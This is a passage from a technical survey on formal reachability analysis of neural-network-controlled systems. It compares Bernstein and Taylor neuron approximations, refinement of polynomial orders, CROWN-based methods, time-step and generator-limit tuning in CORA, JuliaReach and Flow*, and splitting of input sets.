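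Taylor expansion works better than regression on narrow input ranges and worse on wide ones. To bound the Taylor error, the verifier multiplies a bound on the third derivative over the whole range by |z − m|³/6. On [0, 2], the resulting band is 0.67 wide, five times the true width. On [0.9, 1.1], it is 0.00022 wide, which is almost exact and about a tenth of the width of the padded regression band.

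### Bernstein polynomials for networks and for neurons

Some early tools approximated the whole network with one polynomial. Sherlock, for example, uses regression to fit a polynomial to sampled inputs and outputs (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019, *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*). To bound the error, it replaces the polynomial with a piecewise-linear function that stays within a set tolerance, then uses mixed-integer programming and local search to find the largest gap between that function and the network. On TORA, the benchmark with a cart and a rotating weight, the plant analysis covered 20 control steps when given the polynomial but failed after two when given only output ranges.

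ReachNN, the predecessor of ReachNN*, approximated the whole network with a Bernstein polynomial. Constructing the polynomial requires only the network's output values, so the method works with any continuous activation function. But a polynomial of degree k in each of n inputs requires (k + 1)^n values. For k = 2, that is nine values with two inputs and 531,441 with twelve.

POLAR applies Bernstein interpolation to each neuron separately, which takes only k + 1 values because an activation function has a single input. For ReLU, the Bernstein polynomial is never below the function and the gap is largest at zero, so the band is exactly g(0) wide. Huang and colleagues prove that raising the degree never widens it. At degree 2, the band is 0.25, 0.56 and 0.81 wide on the three ranges above, so Bernstein interpolation avoids the closed form's problem on [−1, 9]. Higher degrees narrow the band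 only a little, because polynomials approximate a kink poorly. On [−1, 1], the width is 0.19 at degree 4 and 0.14 at degree 8.

The tanh example above contradicts a claim in an earlier version of the POLAR paper by Huang and colleagues that Bernstein polynomials are always more accurate than Taylor expansions of the same order. That version used Bernstein polynomials for every neuron. Its example was a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of two neurons each and fairly wide inputs. Taylor remainders reached the order of 10^23 in the first hidden layer, while Bernstein interpolation gave a remainder of ±0.132 at the output.

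The later version of POLAR computes both approximations for each neuron, applies each to the incoming Taylor model, and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder. Comparing only the error bands could lead to the wrong choice. Huang and colleagues give an example with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid, whose error bands are 0.00027 and 0.00048 wide. The cubic with the narrower band has a slightly steeper linear term (0.25 against 0.2486), so it magnifies the incoming remainder of ±0.1 more. The published final remainders are about ±0.047 for this cubic and ±0.025 for the other. Recomputing the example with the usual multiplication rule gives about ±0.026 and ±0.025, so the effect is real but much smaller than in the published figures.

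On the quadrotor benchmark, POLAR rarely used Bernstein interpolation. The controller has 192 hidden neurons and the run has 50 control steps, so POLAR selected an approximation method 9,600 times. With an initial set of radius 0.1, Taylor models of order 2 and symbolic remainders, it used Bernstein interpolation in only 4.8% of cases, yet this cut the final remainder of the altitude from 0.0023 to 0.0011. At order 3 it never used Bernstein interpolation. With a radius of 0.4, POLAR completed the run only at order 4 with both techniques, and used Bernstein interpolation in 3.25% of cases. The few neurons with wide input ranges evidently caused much of the looseness in the bounds.

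### How a neuron's error reaches the output

Later layers multiply a neuron's error band by their weights and by the slopes of their own approximations. If the band is ±e and the product of these weights and slopes along the way to the output is s, the neuron adds an error of about ±e|s| to the control input.

In this example, the linear form approximates two ReLU neurons, A and B. A has an input range of [−1, 1], an error band of ±0.25 and a factor s of 0.1. B has an input range of [−0.2, 0.2], an error band of ±0.05 and a factor s of 2. Multiplying each band by its factor gives a contribution to the output error of ±0.025 from A and ±0.1 from B. The closed-form quadratic halves both bands, which reduces A's contribution by 0.0125 and B's by 0.05. B is therefore the better neuron to refine, although its own error is five times smaller than A's.

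When a neuron affects the output along several paths, the verifier can add the paths' factors with their signs if the neuron's error band has its own generator. Factors of 1 and −0.9 then add up to 0.1. A verifier that stores the error as an interval has to add the absolute values, which gives 1.9.

The plant scales the error again. Suppose the control input is the acceleration of a mass and a control step lasts 0.1 seconds. An error of ±e in the input adds ±0.1e to the speed and ±0.005e to the position by the end of the step. Each step adds only a small error, but new errors enter at every step, and errors in speed continue to affect the position.

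Errors in early layers also widen the input ranges of later neurons, which then need wider bands. This is a good reason to use higher orders in the first layers, as Kochdumper and colleagues did on the ACAS Xu networks.

### Raising the order where it matters

In *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) automate the choice of orders. Their method is implemented in CORA.

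1. Approximate every neuron linearly and compute the output set.
2. If the set satisfies the specification, stop.
3. Give each neuron a score, which is its approximation error times its sensitivity. Sensitivity measures how strongly a small change in the neuron's input affects the outputs, and comes from the same derivatives that training uses.
4. Raise the order in the layer with the highest combined score, and compute the output set again.

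Ladner and Althoff also tried raising the order only for high-scoring neurons within the layer, but raising it for the whole layer usually gave better results. This adds no more generators than raising it for only some neurons, because the highest order in a layer determines how many generators it produces. For the same reason, a linear fit for one neuron saves few generators if other neurons in the layer use quadratics.

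The method reuses each neuron's input bounds from earlier rounds and keeps the tightest. A later round can have a tighter set but looser bounds, because the quick bounding method gives loose bounds on products. The linear round has no products, so the bounds of each set are exact.

To test the scores, Ladner and Althoff ran the method on random sigmoid networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer. They used ten networks of each depth and counted how often each score led to the smallest output set.

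| Hidden layers | Error alone | Error × sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 |

With one hidden layer, even random scores produced the smallest set, or tied for it, on five networks, so sensitivity is not worth computing there. With three or more hidden layers, sensitivity clearly helps. Scores based on error alone tended to concentrate refinements in early layers, while the combined score spread them more evenly. On the networks with six hidden layers, the method was up to a thousand times faster than raising every order at once without reusing bounds, and its results were tighter.

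These tests used sigmoid networks, and the score may be less reliable with ReLU. Ladner and Althoff compute the sensitivity at one random point of the input set. If a ReLU neuron is inactive at that point, its derivative is zero and so is its score, even if the neuron is active elsewhere in the set and causes a large error. Averaging the sensitivity over several points would reduce this risk.

The limit on generators also restricts how far refinement can go. To stay below a limit of 10^6 generators after a layer, CORA has to reduce the set before the layer to 1,000 generators if the layer has order 2, 100 if it has order 3, and about 16 if it has order 5. This reduction can lose more precision than the better fit gains, which is why the sets eventually grew out of control in the experiments. Ladner and Althoff prove that the enclosure converges to the exact output set, but only if the number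 of rounds and the limit on generators both go to infinity and δ goes to zero.

They also tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 200 neurons. For ten images, they increased the permitted change per pixel until linear approximations could no longer prove the classification correct. Refinement still proved all ten correct, in 48 seconds on average. The permitted changes they list range from 0.0125 to 0.0257, compared with 0.012 in the original benchmark. Linear approximations could verify part of that increase, so it overstates the gain from refinement.

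The quadrotor result is more relevant to control. With linear approximations in all layers, the reachable set grew explosively after a few time steps. A single refinement that raised the order of the first hidden layer was enough to verify the benchmark in 296 seconds, compared with 1,533 seconds for POLAR. Ladner and Althoff chose the orders once, from the initial set, and kept them throughout the run. This saves time, but the best orders can change as the state moves and different neurons become undecided or saturated.

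### Simplifying high-order sets

A high order leaves the set with many similar terms, such as α² and α⁴, and later operations become looser if they treat these terms as unrelated. *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications in Formal Neural Network Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2024) addresses this by replacing one power with another, merging the two generators and adding an error term that covers the largest difference between the powers.

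Their example is the set

(2, 2) + (1, 2)α₁α₂⁴ + (−1, 3)α₁α₂².

The first coordinate is 2 + α₁(α₂⁴ − α₂²), which stays within 2 ± 0.25 because the two powers nearly cancel. A zonotope enclosure gives each term its own factor and obtains 2 ± 2. Exponent relaxation uses the fact that α⁴ and α² differ by at most 0.25 for α in [−1, 1]. It replaces α₂⁴ with α₂² and obtains

(2, 2) + (0, 5)α₁α₂² + (0.25, 0.5)β.

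Enclosing this set in a zonotope keeps the exact range of 2 ± 0.25 in the first coordinate but widens the range in the second from 2 ± 5 to 2 ± 5.5.

Relaxing high exponents adds less error than relaxing low ones. The largest difference between α and α³ is 0.38, but between α⁵ and α⁷ it is only 0.12. The method therefore relaxes only exponents at or above a threshold set by the user. A low threshold gives a simpler set and tighter zonotope enclosures later, but the relaxation adds more error. The method is most useful just before order reduction or an intersection check, since both usually rely on a zonotope enclosure.

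### Backward linear bounds or forward polynomials

All the methods above work forwards, so they fix each neuron's approximation before accounting for how later layers use its output. CROWN works backwards and can use the upper or the lower line for each neuron, depending on the sign of the weights that follow. For some networks this matters more than the order of the polynomial.

For example, with the halving controller from the earlier sections, CROWN gave the exact range of the next state, ±0.5, when the lower lines had slope 1, but a looser range, ±0.75, when they had slope ½. Forward propagation with the closed-form quadratic gives ±0.625, so CROWN is looser than the forward quadratic when its slope is poorly chosen.

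Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, combine Taylor models for the plant with CROWN for the network. Their tool, DiffReach, represents the state as c + Az + r, where z contains the uncertain initial values and time, and r lies in the remainder interval. CROWN treats z and r as the inputs of an enlarged network. DiffReach also requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that together they form a linear Taylor model:

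u = c′ + Pz + an interval.

The plant analysis can use this result directly, preserving the dependency between state and input. According to Shen and Chou, earlier combinations of the two methods typically lost that dependency by converting the Taylor model to intervals before applying CROWN. For the halving controller, the same-slope bounds are u = −0.75x ± 0.25, which again give the exact range of the next state.

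Shen and Chou chose CROWN because forward linear propagation accumulates too much error, and higher-order Taylor models scale poorly to large networks and are hard to run efficiently on graphics processors. For a swarm of six quadrotors, which has 72 state variables, the linear part of their representation has 5,256 coefficients, and a full set of quadratic terms would add 194,472. Their analysis of this swarm over 100 steps took 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of sampled states. For a robot arm with ten joints, the enclosure of the hand's position was 1.8 to 2 times as wide as the sampled range.

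In one test, a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons replaced the plant. DiffReach was about 100 times faster on it than CROWN applied to all ten steps jointly, but its sets were slightly looser. On a quadrotor, DiffReach took about as long as immrax, which propagates intervals, and gave much tighter sets. These comparisons support the combination as a whole, but they do not measure its advantage over higher-order forward propagation.

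Backward linear bounds are most likely to work better when the network has many neurons and the input ranges are narrow enough for each activation function to be almost straight. They also suit controllers in which the signs of later weights matter, as in the halving example. Forward polynomials work better when a smooth controller receives a wide set of states. For one tanh neuron on [0, 2], a band around a straight line must be at least 0.28 wide to contain the function, even when working backwards, while a band around a quadratic can be as narrow as 0.034.

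Bound propagation can also use curves instead of straight lines. Kern and Sinz use polynomial bounds to verify image classifiers against altered image patches. They report tighter bounds and more verified cases than leading bound-propagation methods. Their networks run once per image, so the result does not show how such bounds behave when a controller runs at every control step.

A user can compare the two approaches on a single control step before starting a full run. The test should start from an enclosure late in the run, where the ranges are widest, and compare the width of the next state in the direction of the specification. Comparing only the ranges of the control input would miss how the input depends on the state.

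## Setting the time step, the polynomial order and the size limit on sets

After enclosing the control inputs, the verifier must enclose the plant's motion until the network next reads the state. The user can adjust the length of the time steps, the order of the polynomials and the maximum number of generators per set. Shorter time steps can tighten the enclosure, but below a certain length they can make it looser as well as slower to compute.

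### The settings in CORA, JuliaReach and Flow*

Flow* is a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations with Taylor models. POLAR-Express and CROWN-Reach both use it for the plant. The table shows which setting is used for each purpose.

| Job | CORA | JuliaReach | Flow*-based tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a time step | time step | follows from the tolerance, `abstol` | time step |
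| Terms in time | Taylor terms of the matrix exponential | `orderT` | Taylor model order |
| Terms in the state | Taylor order of the plant's equations | `orderQ` | Taylor model order |
| Size of the stored set | zonotope order | `orderQ` | Taylor model order |

CORA expands the plant's equations around a point near the centre of the current set. It solves the linear part with the matrix exponential e^(Ah), where A contains the slopes of f and h is the time step, and treats the rest as an uncertain input. A higher Taylor order gives curved sets only if the user also selects CORA's polynomial algorithm. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that the alternative, linearisation, can also evaluate higher-order terms but loses their link to the state. The approximation therefore remains essentially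 linear.

The zonotope order is the number of generators divided by the number of state variables. An order of 50 allows 100 generators for a system with two variables and 600 for one with twelve. Kochdumper and Althoff recommend 50 as a default, though they used 10 for a gene network with up to 48 variables. They consider the time step the most influential setting, followed by the volume ratio at which CORA turns independent generators into dependent ones, which they set between 0.001 and 1.

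JuliaReach's tolerance controls the time step indirectly. The underlying library makes each step as long as it can while keeping the last terms of the expansion in time below the tolerance. For x′ = −x, starting at x = 1, the term of degree 5 has size h⁵/120 for a step of length h. Based on this term alone, a tolerance of 10^−3 allows a step of 0.65 and a tolerance of 10^−9 allows 0.041. Making the tolerance a million times smaller shortens the step by a factor of only 16. If the expansion stops at degree 3, the same change shortens it by a factor of 100.

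The tolerance limits the size of a single term, so a tolerance of 0.001 does not mean that the enclosure is within 0.001 of the true set. Loosening the tolerance has no further effect once a single time step covers the whole control step.

### Guessing the error and checking the guess

The error bound for a time step depends on where the states go during that step, which in turn depends on the error. Tools solve this by guessing an error bound and checking it.

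For example, suppose a Taylor model method encloses x′ = −x, again starting at x = 1, with the polynomial 1 − t + t²/2 and a guessed remainder of ±ε. Inserting this enclosure into the equation and integrating over a step of length h gives the same polynomial with the remainder

[−h³/6 − hε, hε].

If this interval lies inside ±ε, the guess is valid. With h = 0.1, the guess ε = 0.0001 fails because the new remainder extends to −0.00018. The guess ε = 0.001 succeeds, and the new remainder, [−0.00027, 0.0001], is much narrower than the guess. Repeating the calculation narrows it further, so a large initial guess does little harm here.

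If a guess fails, the user can enlarge it, shorten the time step or raise the polynomial order. With h = 0.05, or with one more term in the polynomial, the guess ε = 0.0001 succeeds. If h is 1 or more in this example, every guess fails, however large, because hε is then at least as large as ε.

CORA applies the same idea to the uncertain input that represents its approximation error. It starts from the error set of the previous time step, enlarges it, and repeats the calculation until the enlarged set contains the computed one. In Kochdumper and Althoff's benchmarks, this took one to three rounds. They recommend an enlargement factor of 0.1, which presumably means enlarging the set by 10%, since their algorithm requires a factor greater than 1.

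### Why a smaller time step can loosen the result

Kochdumper and Althoff write that a smaller time step improves accuracy but makes the computation take longer. Accuracy improves as long as the approximation of the plant's motion causes most of the error. But the verifier also adds error when it reduces the set after each time step, and shorter steps mean more reductions.

A simplified model includes both effects. Suppose that each time step adds an error of C·h^(p+1) from approximating the motion, where p is the order of the method, and an error r from order reduction. One unit of time contains 1/h steps, so the total error per unit of time is

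C·h^p + r/h.

The table uses p = 2, C = 1 and r = 2·10⁻⁶.

| Time step h | Error from the motion | Error from reduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | about 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | about 0.002 |

Going from 0.01 to 0.001 takes ten times as many steps and makes the error almost seven times as large. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time step,

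h = (r/(pC))^(1/(p+1)),

which is 0.01 here. At this step the reduction error is p times the error from the motion.

In the model, the best time step also gets shorter as the generator limit rises and longer as the polynomial order rises. If a higher generator limit cuts r to an eighth of its previous value, the best step falls to 0.005 and the smallest total error falls by three quarters. If p rises from 2 to 4 with C unchanged, the best step lengthens to 0.055 and the smallest total error falls from 0.0003 to about 0.00005.

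*Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) describes the same two sources of error. It sketches, without measurements, the volume of the reachable set as a U-shaped curve over the time step, with error from reduction dominating at small steps and error from approximating the motion dominating at large ones. In Goubault and Putot's runs of B1, a time step five times smaller made the enclosure 82% wider. This fits the small-step side of the curve, although the runs do not isolate the cause.

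### What the model leaves out

In practice, the reduction error r falls with the time step h, because a shorter step adds shorter generators, and replacing these with a box adds less error. If r shrinks at least in proportion to h, the term r/h no longer grows as h shrinks. Kochdumper and Althoff's tightest result for the Van der Pol oscillator used a time step of 0.0001 seconds (31,500 steps), and their plot shows the enclosure following the true set closely. Reduction errors evidently did not dominate in that example, even at such a short time step.

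Some of the error from the motion does not disappear as the time step h shrinks. For x′ = −x + x² with states between −0.1 and 0.1, a verifier that linearises around zero has to treat x² as an unknown input between 0 and 0.01. After centring, this input adds an error of about ±0.005 per unit of time for any h. Reducing this error requires a smaller set or a method that keeps x² linked to x.

The model also adds up errors without including how the plant changes them over time. An error in an unstable plant such as x′ = x grows to 2.7 times its size after one unit of time, while in x′ = −x it shrinks to 37%. Early errors therefore matter more than later ones in unstable plants and less in stable ones.

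Finally, the model leaves out the network, whose approximation error enters once per control step, whatever the time step. The time step can be no longer than the control step. In the competition's cart-pole benchmark, the network reads the state every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has at least 500 time steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps make the enclosures looser. Only CORA verified this benchmark, with each side of the initial set reduced to 40% of its original length.

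### How much time each setting takes

Because a shorter time step adds only plant computations, the extra computation time depends on the plant's share of the total. Wang and colleagues list the computation times for the network and the plant separately for POLAR-Express. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes halving the time step would double the plant's computation time.

| Problem, one thread | Network | Plant | Extra total time if h is halved |
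|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4.4 s | 0.14 s | 3% |
| Attitude control | 10.1 s | 0.5 s | 5% |
| Quadrotor | 809 s | 198 s | 20% |
| Spacecraft docking | 25.5 s | 29.8 s | 54% |

On the first two problems, trying a shorter time step would take almost no extra time. Developers whose tool reports only total time could easily miss this.

Raising the Taylor model order slows the computation for both the plant and the network, because the network's layers process the same polynomials. With 12 state variables, a polynomial can have up to 91 terms at order 2, 455 at order 3 and 1,820 at order 4. Multiplying two full polynomials involves about 25 times as many pairs of terms at order 3 as at order 2.

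A higher generator limit makes each time step slower to compute. When the set has many generators, the time for a quadratic operation on a polynomial zonotope grows roughly with the square of their number, so doubling the limit can quadruple the computing time per step. Making the time step four times as long would offset this, because the analysis would need only a quarter as many steps. In the model, if doubling the limit halves r, then doubling it and moving from h = 0.001 to h = 0.004 reduces the error from 0.002 to 0.00027 in about the same computing time.

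To find out which side of the curve a run is on, the user can double the generator limit without changing the time step. If the enclosure becomes clearly narrower, reduction was causing much of the error, and a longer time step may help too. If the width hardly changes, the user can halve the time step or raise the order. The user changes the limit first because a low limit can hide the gain from a shorter time step or a higher order.

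### Adaptive tuning for linear plants

A fixed time step has to be short enough for the most difficult part of the run, so it is shorter than necessary the rest of the time. Adaptive methods choose the settings again at each step.

Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and Althoff (2020), in *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems*, ask the user only for the largest acceptable error. Their method divides this budget among three sources: the motion from the initial states, the effect of uncertain inputs, and order reduction. Errors of the first kind do not accumulate, because the method computes each set directly from the first time interval. The other two do, so each time step receives a share of what remains:

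allowed error = (remaining budget / remaining time) × h.

The method then works as follows.

1. Try a time step slightly longer than the last one, with the coarsest approximation of e^(Ah).
2. If the error exceeds the allowance, improve the approximation. If that is not enough, shorten the step and try again.
3. Reduce the set as far as the reduction budget allows.

For example, suppose the error budget for uncertain inputs is 0.1 over 10 seconds, and the first 4 seconds used 0.03. A step of 0.5 seconds may then add at most (0.07/6) × 0.5 = 0.0058. If it would add 0.012, the step is too long, and the method shortens it by 10% at a time. If the error falls with the square of the step, the method reaches a valid length of 0.24 seconds after seven reductions.

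A valid step always exists, because the allowance shrinks in proportion to h and the error shrinks faster. Wetzlinger and colleagues use this to prove that the method finishes and that the total error stays within the user's bound, if one ignores rounding errors. The method was faster than manually tuned settings on benchmarks from the ARCH competition. It was also about ten times as fast as a genetic algorithm, which searches for settings by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best.

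In *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), giving reduction a larger share of the error budget lets the method remove more generators but leaves less for the other errors. The time steps must then be shorter, and the additional steps produce more generators. The method estimates both effects in advance and chooses the share that should give the lowest zonotope order.

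In a poster on this line of work, Wetzlinger reports a time of 0.49 seconds for a linear model with 270 state variables, compared with 10 to 59 seconds for other tools. A model with 2,000 variables took 49 seconds.

With an error budget, the user still has to guess how much precision the proof needs. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) instead adapts the time step to the property being verified. The algorithm shortens a step when necessary and doubles the step length after four consecutive steps without shortening. It also avoids many reductions by computing each set's range only in the directions it needs and by not building each set from the previous one. Reductions can still be necessary for larger time steps.

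### Adaptive tuning for nonlinear plants

In a nonlinear plant, errors enlarge the set and a larger set causes larger errors, so dividing up an error budget in advance is much harder. The 2021 method of Wetzlinger and colleagues adjusts the time step, the Taylor orders and the zonotope order at each step to find a good compromise between the two sides of the U-shaped curve. It requires no error bound and never repeats earlier steps. For the matrix exponential, for instance, it stops adding terms when the next one would change the result by less than a small threshold.

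For order reduction, the method limits the error instead of the number of generators. To bound the Hausdorff distance between the original set and the reduced one, it deletes the largest entry of each generator to be boxed, adds up the absolute values of the remaining entries in each dimension, and doubles the length of the resulting vector. A generator parallel to an axis has only one nonzero entry, so boxing it adds nothing to the bound. For the generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), what remains is (0, 0.1) twice, so the bound is 0.4. The true distance is 0.14, so the method may keep more generators than it needs. The 2022 follow-up by Wetzlinger and colleagues adds two further bounds and introduces a "gain order", which describes how the time step affects the error of a single step and of the whole run.

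Wetzlinger and colleagues report that their method efficiently computes very tight enclosures on many benchmarks. In the poster's example, a competition system with seven variables, the time step varied throughout the run but stayed below 0.08. The method met the specification for several sizes of the initial set.

This tuning is automatic, but it relies on fixed internal thresholds. The method also adjusts each setting separately, which keeps it simple but can miss combinations like those described above. In *Automating Numerical Parameters Along the Evolution of a Nonlinear System* (Geretti, Collins and colleagues, 2022), the user gives a range or a list of values for each setting, and the tool chooses among them during the run. This suits users who know roughly which values are sensible but not when to change them.

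These methods adapt to the plant, and the published tests described here do not include neural network controllers. In a control loop, the input jumps at every control step, so a time step that suited the end of one control step may be too long for the start of the next. If most of the error comes from the network, even the best time step will not remove that error.

### JuliaReach's settings in the 2026 competition

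Sasaki and colleagues list JuliaReach's settings for each benchmark, and these are useful starting values. The polynomial order in the state, `orderQ`, was 1 for every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tolerance | Order in time | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 10^−9 | 5 | 4.1 s | verified |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 10^−9 | 5 | 825 s | verified |
| Attitude control | 10^−4 | 5 | 7.2 s | verified |
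| Cruise control | 10^−3 | 5 | 0.5 s | verified |
| Navigation, "robust" controller | 10^−3 | 3 | 7.6 s | verified |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 10^−2 | 3 | 0.4 s | falsified |
| TORA, sigmoid and tanh | 2·10^−2 | 3 | 0.1 s each | verified |
| Airplane | 2·10^−2 | 3 | 1.9 s | falsified |
| TORA, ReLU | 3·10^−2 | 3 | 66 s | verified |
| Unicycle | 10^−1 | 3 | 7.1 s | verified |
| Quadrotor | 10^−1 | 3 | 10 s | verified for a smaller initial set |
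| Spacecraft docking | 5·10^−1 | 3 | 7 s | verified for a smaller initial set |

With `orderQ` at 1, the polynomials are linear in the initial state, and the remainder must cover any nonlinear dependence on it. JuliaReach reduces the resulting loss of precision on several benchmarks by also splitting the initial set, since the dependence is closer to linear over a smaller set. On the unicycle benchmark, the developers needed order 10 in 2021, but order 3 in time and order 1 in the state were enough in 2026.

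Tolerance is a poor guide to computing time. The single pendulum has one of the two smallest tolerances but took less time than spacecraft docking, which has the largest. The number of pieces, the length of the run and the plant's equations also affect it. Tolerances are also hard to compare between benchmarks because they are absolute. The docking spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres away in each direction, while the pendulum's angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians.

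The two falsified benchmarks needed little precision. JuliaReach started from a single corner of the initial set, so it only had to enclose one trajectory closely enough to confirm the violation. A user who wants to confirm a simulated violation can therefore begin with a loose tolerance and order 3.

The published list gives only the final settings and no widths, so it does not show whether the single pendulum needed a tolerance of 10^−9 or whether 10^−6 would have been enough. CORA's developers tuned their settings for each benchmark to balance precision against time, so their results are not evidence that one set of defaults works for every problem.

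### A robot with a deadline of 0.2 seconds

When a verifier runs during operation, the deadline limits the settings. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tested this with POLAR-Express on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons steered the robot through a left turn, with obstacles in its path that were absent during training. Every 0.2 seconds, POLAR-Express enclosed the robot's future positions. If the enclosure overlapped an obstacle, a backup controller took over until the network's path was clear again.

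By default, Yang and colleagues used 10 verification steps and order 2 for both the Taylor models and the Bernstein polynomials. They then varied both orders and averaged the computing time over ten trajectories. The average stayed below 0.2 seconds only for Taylor model orders up to 3. Raising the Bernstein order had little effect on the time.

A higher Bernstein order may also have little effect on precision, because a Taylor model of order 2 moves the extra high-degree terms into its remainder. Raising the Bernstein order therefore makes most sense together with a higher Taylor model order.

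Looking further ahead also took more time. With 15 steps instead of 10, the average was 0.26 seconds, which already missed the deadline. (Yang and colleagues call this number of steps the "verification time step", but it is the length of the forecast, not the h used above.) Longer forecasts also made the robot more cautious. The backup controller was active 27% of the time with 10 steps and 32% with 30. Part of this increase comes from detecting obstacles earlier, and Yang and colleagues attribute part to looser enclosures, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

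An average below 0.2 seconds does not guarantee that every run meets the deadline, so the slowest run matters more for a real robot. The user should also allow for the robot's movement during the computation. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, the Turtlebot travels 4.4 centimetres in 0.2 seconds.

Yang and colleagues report computing times for the different orders but no widths, so their results show which settings are fast enough but not which are most precise. A user with a similar deadline can record the slowest time for each combination of settings, discard the combinations that miss the deadline, and compare the widths that the others produce on states saved from earlier runs.

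## Splitting sets into smaller pieces

Besides changing how it approximates a set of states, the verifier can divide the set into smaller pieces, usually boxes, and analyse each one separately. The system is safe if every piece passes. Each piece gets a tighter enclosure than the whole set would, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain variables.

### How quickly the error shrinks

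Over a range of width w, a smooth curve differs from its chord, the straight line between its endpoints, by at most Mw²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. Halving the range therefore divides this bound by four. For tanh on [0, 2], the narrowest bands around lines parallel to the chord shrink at close to this rate.

| Equal pieces of [0, 2] | Widest error band |
|---|---|
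| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.023 |

The same rule applies to smooth nonlinear terms in the plant, such as v cos θ.

The error falls more slowly with intervals. In the example with the halving controller, interval arithmetic gave ±1.5 for the next state because it treated the state and input as independent. If the verifier divides [−1, 1] into k equal pieces, the result is ±(0.5 + 1/k). Two pieces give ±1 and four give ±0.75. The true range is ±0.5, so each doubling of the number of pieces halves the excess.

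For ReLU, the linear band shrinks only in proportion to the input range, but it vanishes once the neuron's input has the same sign throughout a piece. Suppose a neuron receives z = x₁ + x₂, with both variables in [−1, 1].

| Grid | Pieces in which the neuron is undecided | Width of the band there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 of 16 | 0.25 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 of 64 | 0.125 |

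Halving the sides of each piece halves both the band and the share of pieces that have one. The average error therefore falls fourfold, as it does for smooth functions, but the largest error only halves. If the piece closest to the unsafe region is undecided, the error that matters for the proof also only halves.

### The price in pieces

Halving every side of a box with n uncertain variables creates 2ⁿ pieces. With smooth activations and linear approximations, this reduces local error fourfold but takes 4 times the work in two dimensions and 4,096 times in twelve. A hundredfold reduction needs ten pieces per side, or 100 pieces in two dimensions and 10¹² in twelve.

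Only variables that are uncertain at the time of the split count towards n. In the quadrotor benchmark, six of the twelve variables are initially uncertain, so halving every side of the initial set creates 64 pieces. The user can also leave some variables unsplit. If only two of twelve variables enter the system in a strongly nonlinear way, halving just those two creates four pieces and may remove most of the error.

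*Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) measured how much splitting helps when each run is limited to 100 analyses of a network without a plant. Each bisection takes two analyses, so a run ends with about 50 pieces. The table gives the error of the lower bounds computed with an existing partitioning method guided by simulation. The last column is what the rules above predict for 50 equal pieces.

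| Network inputs and bounding method | Error without splitting | Error with splitting | Reduction | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, intervals | 1.50 | 0.25 | 6 times | 7 times |
| 2 inputs, CROWN | 0.215 | 0.0013 | 160 times | 50 times |
| 4 inputs, intervals | 31.1 | 14.0 | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 inputs, CROWN | 4.51 | 0.56 | 8 times | 7 times |

The networks also differ in their number of outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension, but the reductions are close to the predictions in three of the four cases. Splitting helped CROWN much more than it helped intervals. A user who plans to split is therefore better off choosing a linear bounding method first, if it is fast enough to run on every piece.

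### Reach-LP with 16 pieces

In a control loop, splitting can improve precision more than the rules predict for one step, because a tighter set after one step also tightens the next approximation. For example, in the double-integrator experiment in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, dividing the initial set into 16 pieces multiplied ReachLP's computing time by 15.7 and divided its looseness score by 43. For Reach-SDP, the slower method, splitting multiplied the time by 17 and divided the score by only 11, since its bounds were already tighter.

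The specification required the system to stay out of a region where the position exceeds 0.35 and to reach a small box around the origin. Unsplit ReachLP failed to prove this. The other three versions succeeded, so the extra time spent on splitting didn't change the verdict for Reach-SDP.

One figure caption describes ReachLP with splitting as ten times as fast and twice as tight as Reach-SDP, which reverses the ratios in the paper's table and text.

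### Uniform and guided splitting

A uniform grid is the simplest strategy. The user chooses a number of pieces for each variable, and the total is the product of these numbers. The pieces don't depend on each other's results, so they are easy to analyse in parallel, but the grid uses as much computation on easy regions as on difficult ones.

Guided methods choose where to split next. The greedy method of Everett and colleagues works as follows.

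1. Simulate random points from the input set and draw a box around their outputs.
2. Enclose the outputs of the whole input set.
3. Take the piece whose enclosure extends furthest outside the simulated box, and bisect it.
4. Stop splitting any piece whose enclosure lies inside the simulated box, since it can't be what widens the result.

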